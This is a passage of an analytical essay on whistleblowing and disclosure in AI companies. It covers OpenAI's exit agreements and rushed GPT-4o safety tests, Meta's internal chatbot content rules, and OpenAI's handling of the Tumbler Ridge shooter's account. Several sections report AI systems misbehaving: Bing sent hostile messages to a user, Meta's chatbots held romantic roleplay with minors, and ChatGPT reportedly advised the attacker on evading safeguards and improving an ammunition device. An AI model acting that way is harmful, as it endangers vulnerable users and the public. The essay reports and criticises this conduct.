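By 22 May OpenAI had given up most of the arrangement. It said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. That exception left some people bound, and outsiders could not tell how many. OpenAI made no firm commitment on tender offers, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that it did not expect this to change.

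### The Right to Warn letter

Two weeks later, on 4 June, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but all four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. OpenAI had already renounced the equity threat, but it could still dismiss its current employees, and Kokotajlo told the New York Times that they feared retaliation.

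The letter's complaint that companies had only weak duties to share safety information, and none at all towards civil society, was fair in June 2024, before California and the European Union began to require the reports described above. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
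2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

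The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company because it covers confidential information. The signatories limited it by saying that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, but until then they should remain free to go to the public. They did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree about that in the cases that matter.

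OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous "integrity hotline". The hotline met only part of the second request. The signatories wanted a route to outsiders because, they said, confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns except to "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

The letter's signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical faces the same gap in the law. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group for free, made the same point to the New York Times. He had earlier advised Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower.

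The letter revealed no facts about any model or decision, but Kokotajlo gave the New York Times one specific allegation about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India. Microsoft disputed it.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

Unlike most of the risks in the letter, the exit agreements may have broken an existing law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, prohibits impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to its staff. In July 2024 it emerged that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint under this rule. Luskin (2024), who worked for the law firm that represented the complainants, notes in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* that such rules cover private companies as well as listed ones.

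The complainants alleged four violations. They said OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements secret, and waive the rewards Congress created for people whose tips lead to successful enforcement. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI even if it had already corrected the agreements. According to The Decoder, OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy respected employees' rights and that it had changed its processes.

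Even a complete victory would have done little for a former employee who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was careless about safety. The SEC's rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law.

ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* that Senator Charles Grassley's office had obtained the complainants' letter and shared it with the Associated Press. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. He set a deadline of 15 August.

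More than two years later, there is no publicly known SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC may have investigated and closed the matter, since it does not usually announce investigations that end without action. It still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a case against the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements made former staff waive whistleblower rewards, much as OpenAI's allegedly did. Foot Locker paid $148,000 for 148 agreements, well below many earlier penalties. A fine of $1,000 per agreement would matter little to a company that was using millions of dollars in equity to keep one person quiet.

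### Whether an audit would have found the contracts

The terms of OpenAI's exit agreements became public in May 2024, after former employees talked to a reporter and gave her the signed documents. The evidence was very strong, because the company admitted to the terms after the documents came out.

An auditor could have found the same terms without a leak by reading the equity agreement alongside the standard exit papers, but would have needed a reason to ask for those documents. Testing a model would not reveal such terms. The Illinois audits, which check a company against its own safety promises, might also miss them unless the auditor counts employees' freedom to speak as part of the company's internal controls. No duty to report safety incidents or publish test results clearly covered exit agreements in 2024, and none clearly does now.

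### What silence is worth as evidence

OpenAI's exit agreements matter to the case for protecting whistleblowers because they change what outsiders can infer from former employees' silence. The public could not learn from the agreements whether OpenAI's models were dangerous.

Suppose 100 people have left a developer, and 50 of them saw a serious safety problem. If they are free to speak, perhaps 30 of the 50 do so. Of the 70 people who stay silent, 20 saw a problem, or 29%. An outsider who started with a 50% estimate that any given person saw a problem can therefore take some comfort from that person's silence. If a contract deters all but 5 of the 50 from speaking, 95 people stay silent and 45 of them saw a problem, or 47%. Silence is then almost no evidence that a person saw nothing wrong.

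The numbers are invented, but they show why the secrecy of OpenAI's agreement did additional harm. Outsiders who didn't know about the contract would have kept treating silence as mildly reassuring. The effect also matters for the chance that an employee speaks without legal protection (*w0* above). The shortage of disclosures from OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that its staff had little to disclose, and equally poor evidence that they were hiding something, since a gag also silences people with nothing to report.

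*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few former staff had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements. The title refers to a "warrant canary", a company's public statement that it has never received a secret demand for customers' data, which the company deletes if it receives one. Similarly, former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI could say so publicly, and outsiders could then give less weight to the silence of those who had not.

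One objection to using this case to argue for new legislation is that the terms came out through the press, without any special law for AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI dropped most of them within a week. The SEC has not publicly achieved anything comparable. If employees will leak hundreds of pages while their equity is at risk, a statute may add less than its supporters expect.

But by Kwon's account the provision had existed since 2019, so it took about five years to become public. It was also unusually easy to expose, because many people had copies, the documents were sufficient proof, and any employment lawyer could explain what was wrong with them. Few people may know about a failed safety test, and someone who reveals one may need to disclose confidential technical information to be believed. Bills introduced since then would void contracts that forbid such disclosures, which would help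 most with facts that are harder to expose than these were.

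## Employees' accounts of OpenAI's safety decisions, 2023 to 2024

Between May and July 2024, people with inside knowledge of OpenAI told reporters about four things the company had not made public. Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India before a safety board approved the OpenAI model it used. A hacker had stolen internal messages about OpenAI's technology, and executives had kept the theft quiet. OpenAI had rushed a new model's safety tests into one week and had not given one of its safety teams the computing power it had publicly promised.

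The exit agreements were easy to prove once someone handed over the documents, but for these four stories, reporters relied mostly on what people told them, and most of those people stayed anonymous. The accounts also came late. The GPT-4o story appeared two months after the model's release, and the story of the Indian test appeared at least 17 months after the test began. In an August 2024 letter to Sam Altman, two members of Congress observed that OpenAI employees seemed to have raised safety concerns publicly only after a product was out (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

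### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, said in a New York Times article of 4 June 2024, carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft started the test without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

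This was second-hand evidence from one named source, and Microsoft contradicted it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin, but acknowledged that the agreements employees had signed might explain why.

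By 8 August, when Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman, Microsoft had reversed its denial. In their letter, they treat it as admitted that Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval. Kokotajlo was therefore right about the model and the missing approval. They mention no admission that the board did nothing afterwards, so his word is still the only evidence for that part.

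In February, Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India named Gupta had received hostile messages from an earlier version of the chatbot, months before its public launch. It told Gupta, "You are alone and powerless," and when Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called this "a futile and desperate attempt". Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the public preview of Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). All of this was public more than a year before Kokotajlo spoke. He added that the Indian version had also used GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not waited for the board.

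The known harm is slight. Gupta had an unpleasant conversation, and nobody has shown that it was with GPT-4. After the public version of Bing unsettled a New York Times reporter in February 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But the test had produced a warning months earlier, when at least one user in India discovered something similar. A board that had insisted on approving the test could also have asked to see the complaints from India before Microsoft opened the chatbot to more people.

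### The stolen messages and Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. The New York Times first reported the breach on 4 July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with it. The full article is available in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

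Executives told OpenAI's staff about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's printing of the article, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). They did not tell the public or the FBI. The two sources said the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, since they believed the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign government.

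That belief may well have been correct, but by not reporting the theft to law enforcement, OpenAI gave up the most obvious way to check it. In the replies the Times printed, the company did not deny the break-in. Nobody has publicly traced any harm to it. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands, but she was talking about the models of 2024.

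The executives had told the whole company about the theft, but the news stayed inside OpenAI for about 15 months after the meeting. The exit agreements were in force for nearly all of that time and may have kept some people quiet. Others may have agreed with the executives that the theft was minor.

An outsider found a different OpenAI security flaw that same week. On 2 July an engineer, Pedro José Pereira Vieito, pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations as unencrypted text, and OpenAI soon fixed the problem, according to Fortune (2024). Outsiders could download the app and look for faults, but they could not inspect the company's messaging systems this way.

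The theft also led to a dispute over the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI systems. After the break-in, he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024.

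Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI had fired him for leaking other information outside the company, and argued that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that raising them "did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work.

Neither statement establishes why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. The article reports the charge of leaking only from his own account, and Bourgeois ruled out one reason without giving another. An employer can also have a genuine reason to dismiss someone and be glad to have it. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information and what managers wrote about him between the memo and the dismissal, but none of that is public.

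His colleagues saw him warn the board about security and later lose his job. Even if OpenAI was telling the truth about its motive, some of them may have concluded that warning the board was dangerous.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new preparedness framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. On 12 July the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that the testers had compressed these evaluations into one week.

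Three anonymous people said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had set. The company invited employees to a party to celebrate the model before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

OpenAI confirmed much of this. A representative of the preparedness team, who also insisted on anonymity, agreed that the evaluations had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but he said a week was enough to complete the tests. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming. The team rehearsed in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI "didn't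 cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

The two sides agree on how long the tests took but not on whether that was long enough. The fallback plan is the best point in the company's favour, because with it a bad result need not have delayed the launch. But the plan could work only if someone recognised the bad result in time. The preparedness team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reads a scorecard of the risks and advises the leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse the results.

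The employees who complained worried that OpenAI had treated the testing procedure as an afterthought. They expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Washington Post reported no harm from the short testing period. But a company that hurries its tests because it expects a pass may do the same with a model that should fail.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, described on a podcast "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. He spoke under his own name, but he left before the GPT-4o tests, so his account is evidence of a pattern at OpenAI rather than of what happened during the week of those tests.

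OpenAI promised change more clearly in response to this disclosure than to the other three. Held said the company would allow more time in future. The preparedness representative, who had come away from the launch saying, "Let's not do it again," said the team was rethinking its whole approach.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the work. Compute means processing power, mostly time on specialised chips called GPUs, and researchers cannot run large experiments without it.

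In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published by Fortune on 21 May, Kahn (2024) cites about six anonymous sources who said the Superalignment team never received anything close to that share. OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The sources said leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

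OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, had already written under his own name that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which deprived the team of Sutskever's influence. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

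Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish than the headline suggests. One source told Kahn that the company never defined how to count the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or as little as 1% or 2% a year until a large final instalment. OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months after the announcement. At a steady pace, the team would have been due about 17% by then under the first reading (20 × 10/12), about 4% under the second (5 × 10/12), and about 1% to 2% under the third.

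The sources said the total was far below 20%, but Kahn does not say how much the team received. A total of 4% would have been a serious breach on the first reading and roughly on schedule on the second. The refused requests, Leike's complaint and the decision to disband the team with more than three years of the pledge left are better evidence that the company did not treat the work as a priority. OpenAI could respond to the last point that related work elsewhere in the company also counted toward the pledge.

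OpenAI's Superalignment team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This disclosure came too late to help, because OpenAI had just told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them.

Two years later, a former employee named Campbell testified about OpenAI's treatment of its safety teams in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve its AGI Readiness team, and she left because she saw no suitable job elsewhere in the company. According to the newspaper, she learned at the same time that Superalignment would be disbanded, but Kahn's report from May 2024 is better evidence of when that happened. OpenAI won the trial (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce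 Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). Courts can make witnesses testify under oath and by name, but only after someone sues, and the lawyers choose the questions.

### What today's rules would reach

Suppose the same four events happened now, at a developer whose models are large enough for the American and European rules to cover them.

Only the break-in might lead to an incident notice. California requires a notice about stolen model weights only if someone dies or is injured, and the hacker did not reach the weights. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches could apply if the theft of design discussions counts as serious. The AI Office would then learn roughly what OpenAI's staff heard in April 2023, and would probably keep it confidential. An auditor who examined the company's security records should also find the break-in.

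The Indian test might require a release report in California, where the duty to report begins when a developer makes a model available to a third party. Microsoft was a third party, though the developer might argue that a trial is not a release. Even if a report were required, it would have to summarise the risk assessments but would not necessarily have to say whether a board had approved the test. If the developer's own safety framework required that approval, running the test without it would break the law, but the developer would have no clear duty to report the violation.

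An auditor could settle the matter by comparing the date of the board's approval with the date of the first conversation with a user in India. This comparison is ordinary audit work and would have been stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's. But Microsoft ran the test, so the second date may be in its files, and an auditor OpenAI hired might have no right to see them.

A release report for GPT-4o could have accurately listed every test and result without mentioning that the testing was rushed. California does not require developers to disclose how long testing took or whether testers objected. In Europe, the developer would have to explain to the AI Office why it considered the remaining risks acceptable, but it could cite the same list of passed tests. An auditor could reconstruct the week of testing from schedules and messages. However, the auditor would need a standard for how long such tests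 should take in order to call the week too short, and a company that writes its own framework can leave out such a standard.

No reporting duty covers OpenAI's promise of compute. An auditor could use the quarterly budgets and refused requests to calculate what the team received, with far more precision than Kahn's sources provided. However, the Illinois audits check a company against its safety framework, and OpenAI made this promise in an announcement. Unless the framework repeated the promise, the auditor would have no reason to do the calculation.

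A yearly audit could have found the break-in and the missing approval before the New York Times reported them, although the company might have redacted both from the public copy. For GPT-4o, however, employees disclosed the problem sooner than a yearly audit usually would have, and they conveyed the testers' own opinion that the process had failed.

### Speaking without protection

People talked about all four events even though no special law protected AI whistleblowers. The chance that an employee speaks without protection (*w0* above) was therefore well above zero at OpenAI in 2024, at least for facts that many people knew or that angry former colleagues cared about.

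These sources stayed anonymous to protect themselves. Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both, and the Washington Post's sources feared retaliation. Readers find anonymous accounts harder to judge because they cannot tell how close the source was to the events or what grudge the source might hold. A company can also more easily say nothing in response, as OpenAI did when Kahn asked about the 20%. Protection might have persuaded some of these people to give their names or hand over a compute budget. It might also have led them to speak sooner, but the simple formula omits that benefit because it covers only whether a fact comes out.

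Some of these employees might have preferred to complain internally, but OpenAI told senators that it introduced its anonymous hotline only in March 2024, after the Indian test and the break-in, and well into the dispute over compute. Warren and Trahan asked Altman for information that a worried employee would also have wanted when deciding between the hotline and a reporter: how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone who used it.

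## Meta's chatbot rules and OpenAI's decision about a user, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders could have observed almost nothing of what OpenAI's employees described in 2024. In two later cases, outsiders could see the outcome but not the decision behind it. Journalists had found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers before Reuters obtained internal rules that allowed it. Ten days after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canadians learned that OpenAI had reviewed the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

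### What Meta's rules allowed

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram used it to decide which answers were acceptable. Global News carries the full article under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

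The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on how attractive a child was. In one example marked acceptable, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other sections let the chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or make up a story about a living person's health if it added that the story was untrue. The document described acceptable answers as not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so it set the limit of what Meta would tolerate.

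According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Other passages Reuters had raised remained in place, and Meta declined to share the revised version, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the old text.

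Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with that list of approvals, but it is possible, because people who sign off on 200 pages may not read every example. The approvals show that several departments accepted the document, not that the chief ethicist read the passages on children and agreed with them. Drafts and reviewers' comments would probably show whether that happened, but none are public. Still, a contractor who followed the document would have applied those passages whether or not the approvers had noticed them.

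### What the document added to outside tests

The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. A reporter can learn this much by posing as a teenager and keeping the transcript.

But a transcript cannot show why the chatbot answered as it did. Meta might have forbidden such conversations but trained the model badly, never considered them, or considered them and decided they were acceptable. Further tests would show how often the behaviour occurs, but not which of these explanations is right. The leaked document showed that Meta's written rules allowed such conversations.

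The remedy depends on whether the company's rules allowed the answer. If the model gives an answer the rules forbid, the company needs better training or filters. If the rules permit the answer, a contractor checking the model's replies will approve it, and further training may make it more common. The rules also affect who is to blame, since it is harder for a company to call a reply a malfunction when its own rulebook gives it as an acceptable example. Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling content itself is morally different from one that lets users post it, though the legal answers are not yet clear.

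The document has the opposite weakness, because it cannot show how often Meta's chatbots behaved this way or how many children were talking to them. Finding that out takes tests or the company's logs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that internal rulebooks are some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and that he would like AI labs to be more open about such decisions. He seems right about what to expect, but Stone's admission that enforcement was uneven is a reason to keep testing as well.

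Nobody has publicly identified Reuters' source. It was probably someone inside Meta or one of its contractors, since both used the document. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the text was sufficient proof once the company confirmed it, so readers did not need to trust the source or know who it was.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the article appeared. Senator Edward Markey complained, in a letter his office published, that Meta had left the rules alone until Reuters made them public. Reuters reported that the company removed the passages slightly earlier, when it received the news agency's questions, but journalists prompted the change either way. Markey also noted that Meta purportedly bars children from its platforms, yet its rules contained repeated examples of chatbots talking to them. These examples make it hard for Meta to claim that it had not foreseen such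 conversations.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and what they do to protect children. This inquiry is weaker evidence of the leak's effect, because the agency might have acted anyway. The inquiry covered much of the industry, and families had already begun suing chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers.

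### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the posts and sent them to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the user's account. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (20 February 2026) attributes these details to people familiar with the matter.

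Ten days before that article, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI confirmed the central facts at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) also reports that the company acknowledged banning the account without referring it to police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shootings, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The anonymous sources added details about the size of the debate and said that some employees had wanted to call the police.

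OpenAI said it made no referral because the posts did not meet its threshold, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. On 26 February its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what they could see at the time. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the attacker's name became public.

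O'Leary said OpenAI had since loosened its criteria. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

She dated the change only to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about when it happened. The date matters for judging what the disclosure achieved. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in the autumn of 2025, press coverage did not prompt the change. It would also mean that, months before the attack, the company had a rule under which this account warranted a call to the police, and apparently did not recheck the accounts it had already closed.

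OpenAI made other commitments after the article. Solomon summoned its representatives to Ottawa on 24 February, and he and three other ministers said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed them. Two days later O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. After speaking to Altman in March, he said OpenAI would also review previously flagged cases under its new standards and report to the RCMP where needed. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this when BetaKit asked, according to its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

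In April Altman apologised to the town. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted the same month, sets out the current procedure. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether to dismiss it, ban the user or escalate. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation that scores the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The wording of this test has barely changed since June 2025. OpenAI says it has changed how much evidence of planning a reviewer needs before calling a risk imminent, but outsiders can't tell from the post how much that is.

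### Who made the decision

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes new allegations that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command did so, meaning that the plaintiff believes this but cannot yet prove it.

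Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no role. In the statements Bond quotes, he did not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

The most important question about the decision is whether OpenAI's leaders applied a strict rule to a borderline case or set aside their own specialists' advice to avoid bad publicity. Seven months after the disclosure, this was still unknown. The accounts from The Wall Street Journal's sources don't favor either explanation. They said that some employees wanted to call the police, but the specialists may still have been divided.

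The conversations themselves might help, but OpenAI had not shared them with the public or the Canadian government by late February. Mother Jones magazine published details of some in September and November. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), the chatbot advised the attacker on how to avoid OpenAI's safeguards and improve a 3D-printed ammunition device. These exchanges reflect badly on ChatGPT, but they don't establish what the reviewers saw in June 2025, because they date from the months before the attack and some may come from the second account.

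The lawsuits could settle the matter, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over its records of the debate. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company in California, and the province's chief coroner has ordered an inquest, according to headlines collected by the AI Incident Database. The police might have learned of the ban without the press, from OpenAI or from the attacker's devices, but the families would have had much less reason to sue without knowing that OpenAI had reviewed the account. The disclosure made it more likely that other channels would reveal the rest, an effect that the simple formula for the value of protection leaves out.

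### The case for a high threshold

Even after the shooting, OpenAI has reasons not to report every user who describes violence. The company told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit causes a person and their family. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, similarly says that alerting the authorities more broadly could cause unintended harm.

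Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects OpenAI to wrongly flag more users as it tightens its system. He gave two precedents in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026). Companies that automatically reported child pornography also reported parents who had photographed their own child in the bath, and no-fly lists barred innocent people who then struggled to get their names removed. A chatbot company also has to distinguish a planned attack from a fantasy or a role-playing game.

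The arithmetic supports his view, because attackers are so rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack and talk about it. An automated system catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the others. It flags about 10,090 people in total, fewer than 1% of them dangerous. If the company sent all these names to the police, officers would visit more than a hundred harmless people for each real attacker. People in distress might also stop confiding in the chatbot, or in anyone who could report them.

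This is a strong argument against automatic referrals and a weaker one against referring the Tumbler Ridge account, which the automated system had already passed to human reviewers. Suppose reviewers in the invented example dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 80 of the 90 real cases. The police then receive about 180 names, and 44% of those people are dangerous. Few would object to a police visit at that rate. Outsiders don't know how accurate OpenAI's reviewers are. The public has heard about one account that staff disagreed over, whose owner later killed people. There may have been hundreds of similar accounts whose owners did nothing, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether the old threshold was unreasonable or the company was unlucky.

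A referral might not have prevented the attack either. Local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, said the deaths "could have been prevented". A report that she was describing gun violence to a chatbot would have given officers a new reason to act, but nobody can know whether they would have acted.

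Eby also argued, without relying on hindsight, that companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. He called for one national standard. Although Leyton-Brown worries about false alarms, he also thinks society is entitled to regulate reporting and should not leave it to private companies.

### Whether a law or an audit would have found them

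No law examined so far would have required Meta to publish its chatbot rules. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes, so it doesn't cover chatbots that flirt with individual children. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also requires some protections for minors, but companies can keep the rest of their content rules private.

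The Tumbler Ridge decision falls outside SB 53 as well. Even the highest count, eight dead and 27 injured, is below the law's threshold of more than 50 people, and the shooting was not one of the kinds of incident the law covers. The European code's ten-day deadline for reporting a death might apply to a similar attack in Europe if a model had contributed to it. But that report would come after the deaths, and the code would not require one for a decision in June not to call the police.

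Legislators can require companies to report on individual users. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find. When OpenAI made its decision, Canada's privacy law did not require companies to report threats of violence. Four days after the disclosure, Taylor Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under planned online harms legislation. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026). She was still pressing for the change in November, as her party left office.

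An auditor assigned to check how Meta's chatbots protect children would have found the rules easily, by first asking for the company's content standards and then searching them for the word "child". An Illinois audit would give the auditor no reason to ask for those standards, because it is largely limited to a company's promises about catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's decision would have been harder to find, and the result would depend on how the auditor chose cases. Suppose a company investigates 2,000 accounts in a year, and in 40 of them leaders reject a recommendation to call the police. An auditor who draws 100 cases at random has a 5% chance of picking any particular account, but about an 87% chance of finding at least one rejected recommendation. An auditor who asks for all the rejected recommendations gets all 40, if the company records them. The auditor could also report how often reviewers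 and leaders disagreed, a number missing from the debate about the threshold. The auditor would have to read users' private conversations, under the same confidentiality rules as the company's own reviewers.

In the summer of 2025, though, the Tumbler Ridge account would have been one debatable file among many. The auditor might have criticised the threshold and persuaded OpenAI to loosen it sooner. The attack also came eight months after the decision, so a yearly audit could easily have happened after it.

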